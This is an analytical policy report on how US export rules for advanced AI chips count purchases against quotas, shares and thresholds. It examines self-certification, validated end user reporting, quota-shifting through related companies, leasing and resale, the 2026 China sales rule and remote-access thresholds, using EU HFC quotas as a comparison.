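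The buyer knows the most but may be the hardest to punish. A small company in Nairobi with no assets in the United States can ignore a fine, although it would probably care about losing access to American chips. The certificate is also so narrow that the Kenyan company in the example made no false statement in it, so BIS could cite only the broken limit.

Some buyers would have had little reason to cheat, because a company that had used up its allowance could have applied for an ordinary license, with a presumption of approval from BIS while the country's allocation had room. The incentive to cheat would have been strongest once the allocation was full, when an honest buyer would have had to wait or become a validated end user.

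### The case for taking the buyer's word

Export Compliance Daily quotes an official behind the rule who said that its structure would "help us monitor the flow of these chips around the globe". The same official said that BIS had enough resources to enforce the rule, though it could use more. The claim about monitoring is fair relative to the earlier rules. A sale to a country like Poland had previously needed no license, so BIS would have learned from even a bare certificate that a particular company was buying advanced chips.

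The White House also expected the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders to fall within the small-buyer limit. Licensing each one would have taken up staff time on orders from universities and hospitals. A single false certificate was unlikely to do much damage because the quantities were so small. In the Kenyan example, the excess is less than 2 percent of a country's allocation.

Fang-Wei Lin, a former lawyer at the chipmaker TSMC, and Barath Harithas were more skeptical in *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. They wrote that BIS "relies heavily on self-reporting" and asked how it could detect misstatements if it kept no record of its own. They also asked whether exporters had to do anything beyond collecting the certificate, and how BIS would know that the buyer was the final recipient, since a company that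 had used up its allowance might buy through another.

In their first question, Lin and Harithas somewhat understate the information BIS would have had. BIS could have used the advance notices and the C75 filings to build a partial record for many buyers. But it did not commit to building one, and they were right that the certificate alone would not let it check any buyer's total.

In 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revisions To Support Document Requirements for License Applications* ended the requirement that license applicants obtain import certificates and delivery verifications from the importing country's government. BIS presented the change as a way to streamline licensing, and for most goods it probably was. Under a limit on quantity, though, a foreign government's confirmation that 20 million TPP had arrived would have been useful.

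Self-certification was reasonable for sales this small, but the form should have included the buyer's total. A buyer has to calculate that total to know whether it is under the limit, so writing it down would have taken only a minute and given BIS figures to add up.

### What validated end users had to report

BIS asked much more of national validated end users, which could receive far more chips. Each company's limit in a country started at 633 million TPP and rose by 316.5 million a quarter until early 2026, then by about 791 million a quarter until it reached 5.064 billion at the start of 2027. Each of the later increases was about as large as a whole country's three-year allocation. BIS chose the limits to keep these companies' clusters about a year behind the size it expected developers of the most advanced models to need.

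The limits are cumulative, so a company that installs nothing in 2025 can install 1.899 billion TPP in the first quarter of 2026. Chips that fail or leave no longer count toward the limits.

Suppliers would again have had little idea of a buyer's total. BIS planned to publish a list of validated end users so that exporters would know who could receive chips, but the list would not have shown how much of its limit each company had used. Unlike in the small-buyer system, BIS would have received regular figures from the companies themselves.

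By January 15 and July 15 each year, the company had to send BIS an inventory of the chips it had received, their arrival dates and a list of its current customers. From the list, BIS could learn who was using the data center but not how many chips each customer used. A second report, due on February 1 and August 1, also covered the company's parent and subsidiaries. In it, the company had to account for chips by facility, including those it had bought, transferred and installed, and explain any losses.

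BIS made a drafting error in the requirements for the second report. Read literally, they leave countries outside the allied group out of the count of installed chips, though most national validated end users would have had their data centers there. The company also had to report its total computing power, which does cover those countries, and BIS surely wanted the chip count to cover them too.

Reports every six months can make it hard to notice when a company exceeds a limit that changes every quarter. Suppose a company installs enough chips on February 20, 2026 to bring its total to 2.5 billion TPP. The limit for that quarter is 1.899 billion, so the company is over by 601 million, or about 38,000 H100s. Its next report is due on July 15. By then the limit has risen to 3.48 billion, and the company's total is below it. An official who compared the chips' arrival dates with the quarterly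 limits would still find the breach, but almost five months after it happened.

The company was not supposed to wait that long. It had to notify BIS whenever it failed to meet a requirement, keep its records for five years, and let BIS review them on site. Suppliers that reexported chips to validated end users also had to report the quantities twice a year, so BIS would have had a second source for many deliveries. An outside assessor had to certify the company's security every year, but BIS did not ask the assessor to confirm the number of chips.

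Losses would have been the weakest part of the count. If a company at the 5.064 billion TPP limit reported that 2 percent of its chips had failed, it could install another 101 million TPP, almost four times a small buyer's yearly allowance. Inventing resales or moves would have been harder, because the company needed authorization to transfer chips anywhere except to its own validated sites. BIS required verifiable disposal procedures for failed chips, which would have left at least some paperwork.

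### Mistakes, delays and lies

A total can be wrong because the company made a mistake, a report has not arrived yet, or someone lied. The reporting duties differ in which of these problems they can reveal.

| Duty | Mistake | Late or missing report | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small buyer's certificate | May prompt the buyer to check its records | No | Only if the buyer had already reached the limit |
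| Exporter's advance notice | Yes, if BIS adds up the notices | No | Yes, if the exporter is honest and the shipment is large enough |
| Certificate copy after shipment | Rarely, because it has no quantity | No | Rarely, for the same reason |
| Small buyer's email at the limit | Only once the buyer notices | No | No, because a liar would not send it |
| Export filing with code C75 | Yes, for shipments from the United States | Yes, if BIS has no certificate for a shipment | Yes, for shipments from the United States |
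| Validated end user's two reports | Yes, if they disagree or the dates show a breach | Yes, because BIS knows when they are due | Not if both contain the same lie |
| Reexporter's report | Yes | Yes, if the buyer has not reported the delivery | Yes, if the reexporter is honest |
| Review of records on site | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the company has falsified its records too |

Because validated end users report on fixed dates, BIS would notice on July 16 if one had not sent its inventory. Small buyers have no such date, so if one sent no email, BIS could not tell whether it had bought no chips or too many.

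The penalties were also much heavier for validated end users. BIS could revoke their status in one country or worldwide and refuse them future licenses. A company with several large data centers would lose far more from this than it could gain by hiding a few hundred chips, so most such companies would have had good reason to keep accurate records.

The same threat could discourage a company from admitting a mistake. Suppose its staff find in May that it went over the limit in February. It has to tell BIS at once, but the rule lists revocation as a possible penalty and does not guarantee leniency for companies that report themselves. If it waits until July, the limit will have risen, and BIS may never compare the dates. BIS could have encouraged reporting by promising not to revoke a company's status over a first mistake reported and corrected within, say, 30 days.

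## How can a quota be shifted from one company to another?

A company that has used up its allowance can sometimes get more computing power by using another company's allowance. It might control a second company that buys the chips, run chips that another company owns, or buy chips that another company has already imported. It might also change its legal status so that its purchases count against a different limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deliberately allowed some of these shifts in its January 2025 rule. The regulator can be wrong about who controls the computing power even when every purchase record is accurate.

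### Thirty buyers or one?

Under the small-quantity exception, each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year. BIS did not limit the number of buyers, so the amount a country could receive outside its allocation depended on how many separate companies it had.

| Unrelated buyers | Yearly total, in millions of TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| 10 | 269 | 17,000 |
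| 24 | 645.6 | 40,800 |
| 30 | 807 | 51,000 |

Thirty unrelated companies could receive more in one year than the 790 million TPP that BIS planned to license to a whole country over three years. If one person secretly controlled all thirty, they would have thirty times the intended allowance. Twenty-four companies could together exceed the 633 million TPP that a national validated end user could hold in early 2025, and they would have none of its security and reporting duties.

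BIS's main defense was to count by ultimate parent. This works well for an ordinary corporate group, but BIS defined the buyer as the "ultimate parent entity" and did not define "entity" in the exception. If one person owned thirty companies directly, without a holding company, each company could argue that it was its own ultimate parent. BIS would probably have rejected the argument, but it would have had a stronger case if the definition had mentioned individuals.

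If two groups each own half of a joint venture that runs data centers, neither is obviously its ultimate parent. The exception sets no ownership percentage for deciding whether the venture's chips count against one group's allowance, both groups' allowances, or a separate one.

### What an ownership check can find

A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if the shares are in someone else's name. To find that person, an investigator looks up the company's shareholders, then the shareholders of any companies among them, and continues until only people are left. The investigator has to do this for every buyer and compare the results to find quota-shifting. The search can fail if a friend or employee holds shares for the real owner, or if a country keeps its company records secret.

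Exporters already make some of these checks for other reasons. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, write that exporters now mostly collect documents to confirm that a buyer is not a front for a restricted company. They propose that exporters also use specialized platforms to search corporate filings for hidden links. They rate such checks as moderately effective and recommend them for screening buyers before export, since they cannot show what a buyer does afterward.

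These checks are designed to find restricted owners, so the businesswoman with thirty companies could pass them for every company if she has a clean record. To notice the problem, someone has to compare the buyers with each other, and an exporter that sells to only two of them cannot do that. BIS would have received certificates from all thirty and might have noticed the same signature or address on several. But the form did not ask for a shareholder list or any other evidence of ownership.

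BIS planned to look much more closely at who owned validated end users, mainly to check for Chinese influence. These users had to report stakes held by companies from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. A company traded mainly on a stock exchange in an allied country could leave out stakes below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. To apply this threshold, BIS added together the stakes of investors who were affiliated or acting in concert. The small-buyer exception could have used a similar test for companies that coordinated their purchases.

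It is less clear whether two sister companies could each become a national validated end user in the same country. BIS set the limit per company and allowed several validated companies in one country, but did not specify whether companies with the same parent shared a limit. If each had its own limit, two sisters could together hold 10.128 billion TPP by 2027. BIS would probably have noticed the shared parent, because each company's report had to cover its parent and subsidiaries, and BIS could have refused the second application.

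### The Affiliates Rule

BIS has written a general ownership test, the Affiliates Rule, but it is currently suspended. The rule would automatically extend Entity List restrictions to any company that is at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties, as BIS explains in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). The Entity List is a US list of foreign parties that need a license to receive certain exports.

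This test adds stakes together, so a buyer is restricted if one listed company owns 30 percent of it and another owns 25 percent. The test also applies through a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of a buyer, the holding company is restricted, which makes the buyer restricted too, even though the listed company's economic share of the buyer is only a quarter.

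An exporter may know that a listed company owns part of a buyer but be unable to find out how much. The rule included a warning for this case, "Red Flag 29" (International Trade Insights, 2025). The exporter had to determine the share or obtain a license before going ahead.

The rule took effect on September 29, 2025. The Trump administration agreed to suspend it as part of a trade deal with China, and the suspension began on November 10. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS extended it through January 10, 2027, in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). As of early December 2026, the rule is not in force, but it will return in January unless BIS acts again.

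For now, BIS has returned to what Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule One Year Effective November 10* (2025) calls the "legally distinct" standard. Under it, Entity List restrictions generally apply only to the listed companies and not to separate companies they own. The gap this leaves is smaller for advanced chips, because a separate license requirement still applies to companies with a parent in China.

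BIS estimated that the one-year suspension would save exporters 245 license applications. That is few for a worldwide rule, but the estimate excludes the time exporters would have spent tracing the owners of buyers that turned out not to need a license.

Even if it were in force, the Affiliates Rule would not stop quota-shifting, because it tests whether a restricted party owns the buyer, not whether two buyers have the same owner. BIS could adapt the test by making companies share one allowance if the same person or group owns at least 50 percent of each. That would settle the businesswoman's case and those of most joint ventures. Some owners would respond by keeping 49 percent and giving the rest to a loyal partner, so the test would also need to cover control by other means.

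### How the European Union counts related companies

The European Union has dealt with the same problem in its quotas for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners that warm the climate when they leak. Since 2015 it has capped the total quantity that companies may put on the market each year and divided that total among them. It measures quotas in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which makes different gases comparable, much as TPP does for chips.

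Established companies received most of the quota based on their past sales, and newcomers could apply for part of a reserve. In the first round of allocation, the 2014 regulation limited each applicant to an equal share of the reserve. If 100 companies applied, each could receive up to 1 percent, so a person who controlled ten of them could receive 10 percent.

The quota was free and valuable. *Strengthening the F Gas Regulation* (2020), a paper from the environmental campaign group ECOS, estimated that the EU had given up more than €8 billion in revenue over six years. At the paper's assumed price of €10 per tonne, that implies more than 800 million tonnes of free quota. ECOS was arguing for an auction or a fee, and its estimate depends heavily on the assumed price. But even at half that price, an extra company with a quota of 10,000 tonnes would be worth €50,000 a year to its owner, far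 more than it usually costs to register one.

The number of newcomers grew sharply. Some were doubtless real businesses that wanted a share of a profitable market, so the growth alone does not show how many were shells. In April 2019, four years after the quotas began, the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/661*, under which the registry treats companies with the same beneficial owner as one applicant when it allocates quota. The first to register normally receives the allocation, but the owner can choose another. In the example, the ten related companies become one applicant among 91, and their maximum share falls from 10 percent to about 1.1 percent.

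The 2019 regulation also requires companies to keep their registration details up to date, and it provides for refusing, suspending or canceling registrations. The EU now allows only one registered company at each physical address. Officials can apply this test without working out who owns each company, but it is crude. It can exclude an honest trader who shares a building with another, and a cheat can get around it by renting a second office.

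It is hard to tell how much the ownership rule achieved. Owners who disclose all their companies no longer gain by splitting, but those who register companies in someone else's name may still receive several shares. The European Commission's evaluation of the HFC system also reported continuing problems with illegal imports. The ownership rule cannot stop smugglers who use no quota, since they have no reason to set up shell companies. The EU's experience is therefore better evidence that company-based quotas encourage splitting than that ownership checks prevent it.

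BIS had even more reason to check ownership. An HFC trader with ten companies takes quota from other newcomers but doesn't enlarge the reserve. Under BIS's small-quantity exception, each new company got its own allowance of 26.9 million TPP, so splitting one company into several would have increased the total a country could receive. The exception also didn't require buyers to register before their first purchase.

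The EU later decided to charge €3 per tonne for quota, which addresses the incentive more directly. Shell companies are less attractive when the owner has to pay for each one's allocation. A fee for small chip buyers would have had a similar effect, but it would also have burdened the universities and hospitals that the exception was meant to help.

### When one company owns the chips and another runs them

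Suppose an American leasing company owns servers in Nairobi that a Kenyan company runs. Under the small-quantity exception, the chips would normally count against the American company's quota, because it owns them. It could then place only 26.9 million TPP a year with all its customers combined.

BIS let owners based in the United States or the 18 allies count the chips they received against the limit of the company that would operate them. An American company that leased chips to ten operators and used each one's full limit could receive chips totaling 269 million TPP in a year. An owner based in Kenya could not count its chips against an operator's limit, even if the operator was American.

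BIS did not explain the clause, but it probably wanted to let American and allied companies finance computing power abroad without using up their own small allowance after one or two customers. These companies are also easier for BIS to investigate than thirty unknown ones. The shift is reasonable if BIS reduces the operator's remaining allowance by the amount shifted.

The paperwork did not ensure this, because the owner signed the certificate and the form had no place to name the operator or record whose limit the chips counted against. Suppose a Kenyan operator ran 26.9 million TPP of the American company's chips and then wanted to buy the same amount. Its own certificate would cover only what it had received under the exception, and the leased chips had gone to another owner. The operator could therefore sign truthfully and end up running 53.8 million TPP. A line for the operator's name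 and signature would have fixed most of this problem.

The clause also refers to the operator only as a "different entity". BIS counted owners by ultimate parent but did not say it would do the same for operators. A group with five operating subsidiaries might therefore have claimed five limits.

Validated end users faced a stricter rule. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed BIS approval, so an unapproved operator could not gain control of a large cluster by finding an approved owner. The owner submitted the application and had to identify the other companies involved in running the data center. BIS did not apply the joint approval requirement to small buyers, probably because their exception was meant to be simple.

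### When small holdings become a large cluster

The thirty small buyers would together own about as many chips as a very large data center, but 1,700 H100s in each of thirty cities are much less useful for training one advanced model than the same chips in one place. The chips in a training cluster divide the work and combine their results before starting the next step, so if the connections between them are slow, they spend most of their time waiting.

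If a model has 100 billion weights and each site has to send 2 bytes per weight after every step, each site sends 200 gigabytes per step. This takes 160 seconds over a connection of 10 gigabits per second and 4 seconds over one of 400 gigabits per second. If the calculations for each step take 10 seconds, the chips work about 6 percent of the time with the slower connection and about 71 percent with the faster one. These simplified figures show why fast networks can make separate sites behave more like a single cluster.

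Researchers have also developed training methods that let sites exchange results less often. If the sites in this example communicated once every 500 steps, communication would take up only about 3 percent of the time, even over the slower connection. Such methods can make the model somewhat worse and require careful engineering, so distance is still an obstacle, but a smaller one than before.

Distance would not matter if the thirty owners put their servers in the same building. The exception limited how much each owner received, but not the size of the building or how many chips one operator could run for owners from quota countries. The operator could connect all 51,000 H100s and rent them to one customer as a single cluster. No owner would exceed its yearly limit, but the cluster would defeat the purpose of an exception for small purchases.

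A customer using an existing model would not need fast connections between the thirty sites. It could run a copy at each site and send each request to one with spare capacity. It could also run many small experiments side by side. For these purposes, thirty small holdings are nearly as useful as one large one.

Renting the chips would not have counted as exporting them. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was outside its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The November 2026 rule has narrowed that position for large rentals to companies from China and other embargoed countries.

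The 2025 rule barred validated end users from renting chips to customers based outside the allied group for training the most advanced controlled models, and buyers in allied countries had to make a similar promise. The small buyer's certificate included no such promise, so small owners might have been able to rent their chips to a customer that had already used up its own allowance. The records would still correctly list the owners as the buyers.

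### Resale, relocation and buying the whole company

A company can also acquire another company's chips after delivery. Suppose company A has used up its allowance and company B has not. B buys 1,700 H100s under the exception and sells them to A. BIS's records show about 26.9 million TPP for each company, but A has almost 54 million and B has none. The recorded import total is still correct.

BIS tried to prevent this by allowing only direct sales to the final buyer. The exception did not cover sales through distributors or transfers within a country, so B would need a license to sell to A. But B can sell the chips without telling anyone, and CSIS points out that exporters generally cannot see whether their customers pass chips on.

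Exporters also have limited responsibility for what happens to the chips later. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and server makers are not liable if a reseller diverts chips unless they have "knowledge" of it. They may not deliberately avoid finding out, and they must ask questions when they see warning signs. An order for 1,700 H100s from a company with five employees and no data center would be a fairly obvious warning sign, but a real cloud company's plan to sell half the chips it orders would be much harder to spot.

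The ban on distributors would have made buying harder for honest buyers. Avellar and Grunewald describe a market in which a few large distributors supply many smaller resellers, who sell to the final customers. A small buyer that normally used a local reseller would have had to find a supplier that could ship to it directly, or apply for a license. But BIS would have had a shorter chain of companies to check.

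Company A might also buy company B instead of its chips. US export rules define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user, so if A buys all of B's shares and B keeps running the same servers, the purchase may not count as a transfer. The exception counted chips when they arrived, and both companies were within their limits then. BIS would presumably combine the two companies' purchases after the acquisition, but the rule did not state whether B's earlier purchases counted against A. BIS could have closed this gap by treating the acquisition as A's receipt of all the chips B had bought that year.

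National validated end users could legitimately make room under a country's limit by moving chips abroad, because chips stopped counting once they left the country. A company that had reached its limit in Indonesia could move 500 million TPP of chips to Poland and install the same amount of new chips in Indonesia, provided it had validated status in both countries and enough room under its Polish limit. The count would stay accurate as long as BIS added the chips in Poland when it removed them in Indonesia. Companies with universal status had to notify BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries, which would have given officials time to update both figures.

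### A change of status

A company can also move its purchases to a different quota without involving another company. Suppose a Polish company receives 26.9 million TPP under the small-quantity exception in 2025 and another 300 million under an ordinary license. In early 2026 it becomes a national validated end user, with a limit of 1.899 billion TPP. If all its earlier chips count toward that limit, it can add about 1.572 billion TPP, none of which will count against Poland's allocation.

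BIS wanted companies to make this change. The main risk to the count comes during the transition, when the 300 million already licensed might or might not stay on Poland's ledger.

The rule was no clearer about a company that lost its validated status. If BIS revoked the Polish company's status after it had installed 1.899 billion TPP, the chips would still be in Poland. BIS could require licenses for further purchases, but Poland's ledger included only licensed chips, and most of the installed chips had arrived without a license. The rule had no procedure for adding them to the ledger. It also did not specify whether the company had to keep sending inventories, so BIS might have lost its best source of information when it had reason to distrust the owner.

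A change of parent could have a similar effect. If an American group bought a Polish company after Poland's allocation was full, the company could claim the presumption of approval for American and allied companies and argue that the quota no longer blocked its purchases. But the paragraph on country allocations also covered companies headquartered in countries like Poland, so on a literal reading both policies applied. BIS would have had to decide which one took precedence. It would also have had to decide whether a Polish company could count as Irish because it had a new holding company in Dublin with little more than a mailing address.

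## What must be counted when the limit is a share or a threshold?

To enforce a fixed limit, a regulator needs one running sum. To enforce a share, such as a quarter of a company's chips, it needs two, because the permitted amount changes whenever the total changes. For a threshold, someone must first decide which buildings and customers to add together before anyone can tell, for example, whether a data center gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP. BIS used shares in its January 2025 rule for global cloud companies and its January 2026 rule for sales to China, and a threshold in its November 2026 rule on remote access.

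### A quarter of what?

Under the January 2025 rule, a cloud company with universal validated end user status could place up to 25 percent of its AI computing power in countries outside the allied group, and up to 7 percent in any one of them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* also required an American company to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

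A company with 10 billion TPP, or about 630,000 H100s, could therefore place up to 2.5 billion outside the allied group, with no more than 700 million in any one country. The 700 million is slightly less than the 790 million TPP that BIS allotted to all of a country's ordinary buyers combined. But the shares had no absolute ceiling, so a company with 100 billion TPP could place 7 billion in Malta.

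The share limits tied a company's growth abroad to its growth at home. A company at the 25 percent limit would have to add 3 TPP in allied countries for every 1 TPP it added outside them. A company at the 7 percent limit in one country would have to add about 13 TPP in other countries for every 1 TPP it added there.

The denominator was the TPP of all the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. BIS would have had little independent information about this total, because most of the chips would be in the United States. When Nvidia sells servers to a data center in Virginia, it needs no export license and files no export declaration. BIS could see more of the numerator. A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, introduced a filing code for shipments to universal validated end users, but the code would not have covered servers shipped directly from Taiwan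 to Brazil.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the company responsible for staying within its shares. BIS would have taken the denominator, the company's total computing power, from the chip accounts the company had to submit every February and August. If a company with 10 billion TPP reported 11 billion, it could place an extra 250 million TPP abroad, or about 15,800 H100s, and still report a share of 25 percent. BIS could have compared the report with chipmakers' sales records, but that would not have worked for chips the company had designed for its own use.

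One advantage of a share over a fixed limit is that it doesn't change when every chip's speed is overstated by the same factor. If a company mistakenly uses the datasheet speed with sparsity for every chip, it doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the share is still correct. The same mistake would double a running total. A share is wrong when the error affects chips in one place more than in another, for instance if the company still counts retired servers in the United States.

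The denominator can also fall when nothing changes abroad. A company with 2.4 billion of its 10 billion TPP outside the allied group has a share of 24 percent. If it scraps 1 billion TPP of old chips in Ohio, its share rises to 26.7 percent. The share rises by the same amount if the company sells those chips to a bank and leases them back, because BIS counted the chips a company owned, not the ones it used.

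It's unclear whether this would have broken the rule. BIS wrote that a company could not "transfer or install" more than its share outside the allied group, and a company that scraps servers in Ohio does neither. The next shipment abroad would presumably have been a violation. BIS said it would measure the American companies' 50 percent limit on the two reporting dates, so a company could have exceeded half in March and been back under it by August 1. BIS set no measurement date for the 25 and 7 percent limits.

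BIS would at least have had time to ask for current figures, because a company had to notify it 180 days before the first shipment to a new data center. The notice period for small buyers was far shorter.

### Half of American sales

The January 2026 rule on sales to China also uses a share, but the denominator is a product's sales in the United States. President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), an article in a legal journal. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, but more and faster memory.

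To have an application reviewed on its merits and not under a presumption of denial, the exporter must give BIS evidence that the product meets this condition:

TPP exported to China and Macau ÷ TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States ≤ 0.5

The denominator counts shipments to American customers from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. Suppose those customers have received 1 million H200s, or 15.8 billion TPP. Exporters may then send up to 500,000 H200s to China and Macau. Those chips would total about ten times the TPP that the 2025 rule allotted to an ordinary country for three years.

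| Step | Shipped in the US | Total for China and Macau | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier exports | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 30% |
| Application for 150,000 more | 1,000,000 | 450,000 | 45% |
| Application for another 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 550,000 | 55% |
| The same application after more US sales | 1,100,000 | 550,000 | 50% |

The third application fails the test, but the exporter can resubmit it once American customers have received another 100,000 chips. At the limit, China and Macau would have received a third of all H200s sold in the two markets combined.

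BIS wrote that the conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Cumulative sales measure those capabilities only loosely. A chip that an American customer bought in 2024 and has since scrapped still raises the limit on exports to China by half a chip. The numerator also leaves out chips that China makes for itself, chips smuggled in, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

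### Units, versions and several exporters

In the preamble, BIS described the condition as a comparison of the quantities of the product shipped, but the regulation compares TPP. The two methods give the same share for a single chip with a fixed TPP, but they can differ if the manufacturer sells more than one version.

In a hypothetical case, a chip comes in two versions, one with 16,000 TPP and one with 12,000. American customers have bought 600,000 of the faster version and 400,000 of the slower one, and Chinese customers want only the faster one. If BIS counts units across both versions, Chinese customers can buy 500,000 chips. If it counts TPP across both, the limit is 7.2 billion TPP, or 450,000 of the faster chips. If it treats each version as a separate product, they can buy only 300,000. This last figure is probably right, because the regulation identifies a product by its TPP, bandwidth,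 memory and power consumption.

Counting is harder when several companies export the same chip. Nvidia might apply to send 400,000 H200s to China while a server maker applies to send 200,000 inside its own machines. Against 1 million American sales, each application is below half, but together they come to 60 percent. BIS refers to the "aggregate TPP" exported to China or Macau, without limiting it to the applicant's own exports, so the applications should count together. The server maker can't see Nvidia's exports, but BIS can because it licenses both companies.

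BIS was in the reverse position under the 2025 shares. It had some records of the numerator and would have had to rely on the company's figure for the denominator, but it could do little about an error in either until the next report. Under the China rule, BIS can refuse the license. It would still need to count licenses it has granted that exporters have not yet used toward the limit. If it counted only completed exports, it could approve two applications for 300,000 chips each before either shipment left.

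The exporter has to supply the American figure, and BIS promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant certifications. A manufacturer should know how many chips it has sold, but finding out where customers use them is harder. An American cloud company might receive 50,000 H200s in Texas, apparently for use in the United States, and later move 20,000 to Malaysia without the manufacturer ever hearing of it. If a Taiwanese factory builds the chips into servers before they reach Texas, there is another step to trace.

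### What the certificates and the laboratory can show

The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. BIS requires a description of the Chinese data center's physical security and of how its owner screens customers. The exporter must list any intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia and five other countries, and certify that the chips are not for military use. These conditions help determine who should get the chips but do not affect the count.

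An independent American laboratory must test every shipment before export. The laboratory can't have a financial stake in any party to the sale, and BIS can revoke its qualification at any time. It must confirm that the chips' TPP, memory and bandwidth are no higher than the application states. It may test a sample from each batch, so its certificate is good evidence of the TPP per chip but weaker evidence of the number of chips.

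However, the testing laboratory has to be in the United States, so chips from Taiwan must enter the country before they go to China. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* notes that importers would presumably owe a 25 percent tariff on them. A company that wanted to export more H200s than it had declared would therefore have to get them past American customs twice. BIS kept its presumption of denial for chips shipped directly to China from other countries.

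BIS set no maximum per customer in the rule, so one Chinese company could in principle receive everything the 50 percent condition permits. Officials could put a lower limit in an individual license, but outsiders would have trouble finding out, because the Export Control Reform Act generally keeps license information confidential. For the same reason, there is no public figure for the H200s BIS licensed in 2026 to check the numerator against. The dashboard planned under the 2025 rule would have shown such a figure for each country.

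The numbers in public debate can therefore be misleading. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026), a blog post from a data center services company, relays an estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, that 850,000 H200s reaching China would be about twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026, measured in equivalent chips. The estimate covers permitted exports, not deliveries. Under the 50 percent condition, exporters could ship that many only after American customers had received 1.7 million H200s.

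### Twelve million TPP, but added across what?

The November 2026 rule applies to chips for data centers that rent computing power to companies from China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries. An exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the data center will give such companies access to more than 12 million TPP. If each server has eight H100s, the 95th server crosses that threshold.

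The size of the rest of the data center doesn't affect whether it crosses the threshold, but it can matter a great deal afterward. BIS requires a license for advanced chips "destined for use in data centers" that provide this much access. On a natural reading, an operator with 100,000 H100s that rents 760 of them to a Shanghai company needs a license for its next delivery, even if the new chips are for a hospital in Jakarta. Many such operators would probably drop the Chinese customer.

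TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how long anyone uses them. A customer that rents 757 H100s for an hour gets the same TPP as one that rents them for a year. If the chips run at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, a year's rental provides about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The 2025 rule controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take these chips over ten years. A Chinese company that rents just under the threshold from one data center therefore can't get close to that level.

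Morrison Foerster explains that the licensing threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which are networked so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents 5 million TPP to Chinese companies at each of three separate sites, every site is well below the threshold. But if the sites are linked, the total is 15 million and the next chips need a license.

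More and more sites are likely to be linked. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that limits on power and cooling are pushing the largest AI clusters beyond single buildings, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect them across regions. Counting each building separately would miss such a cluster. But ordinary cloud companies also balance work between sites and keep backup copies of data, so they will have to determine how much of this makes their sites a "unified whole". Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the computing power they rent to companies from embargoed countries separate from the rest.

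It is also unclear whether customers should be counted together or separately. In one part of the rule's introduction, BIS refers to companies headquartered in embargoed countries, and in another to access for "an entity" headquartered there. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 5 million TPP at the same site, their total is over the threshold, but none of them is over it alone. Adding the customers together is the safer reading and fits the word "aggregate". Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding as points on which companies should send BIS comments by January 19, 2027.

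Neither reading covers a Chinese company that rents 11.9 million TPP from each of ten unrelated operators. It would have 119 million TPP, or about 7,500 H100s, and each operator would see only its own contract. If the company used its own software to join the ten sites for a training run, the sites might well count as linked, but the operators might not know. The small buyer's two orders create the same problem for shipments. BIS could reduce the problem by asking large customers to declare what they rent elsewhere.

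### What an exporter has to know

The exporter needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use when it ships. Under US export rules, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, so a supplier that reads in the press that a data center's main tenant is a Chinese AI company can't avoid the requirement by not asking.

The standard is more lenient toward exporters than a requirement to be correct would be. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 2,000 H100s to a Singaporean reseller, which rents them to a company from Shenzhen. BIS covers direct and indirect access, so the operator's total should include those chips. But if the operator and its supplier made reasonable checks and the reseller lied, they may not have had knowledge. The threshold has then been crossed, but those who know about it don't want to tell BIS.

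BIS expects exporters and data centers to do "robust due diligence", including on who directly or indirectly owns their customers. They need to repeat these checks because ownership can change. For example, a Singaporean startup could rent 1,000 H100s for a year and sell itself to a Shanghai company partway through. The servers and the contract would stay the same, but 15.8 million TPP would now go to a company with a Chinese parent.

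BIS dealt with such cases by applying the license requirement to later changes of use. If a data center begins to provide access above the threshold after its chips have arrived, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even for a company that had no part in the original export. The operator therefore has to keep the total up to date, while a supplier using the 2025 small-quantity exception had to check it only when shipping.

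The operator also has to know what some customers use the chips for. BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. A Chinese shopping company could rent 3,000 H100s for recommendations without triggering the requirement. If it trained a language model on them at night, the exemption would presumably no longer cover those chips. An operator can read a customer's contract, but it usually knows much less about the programs the customer runs.

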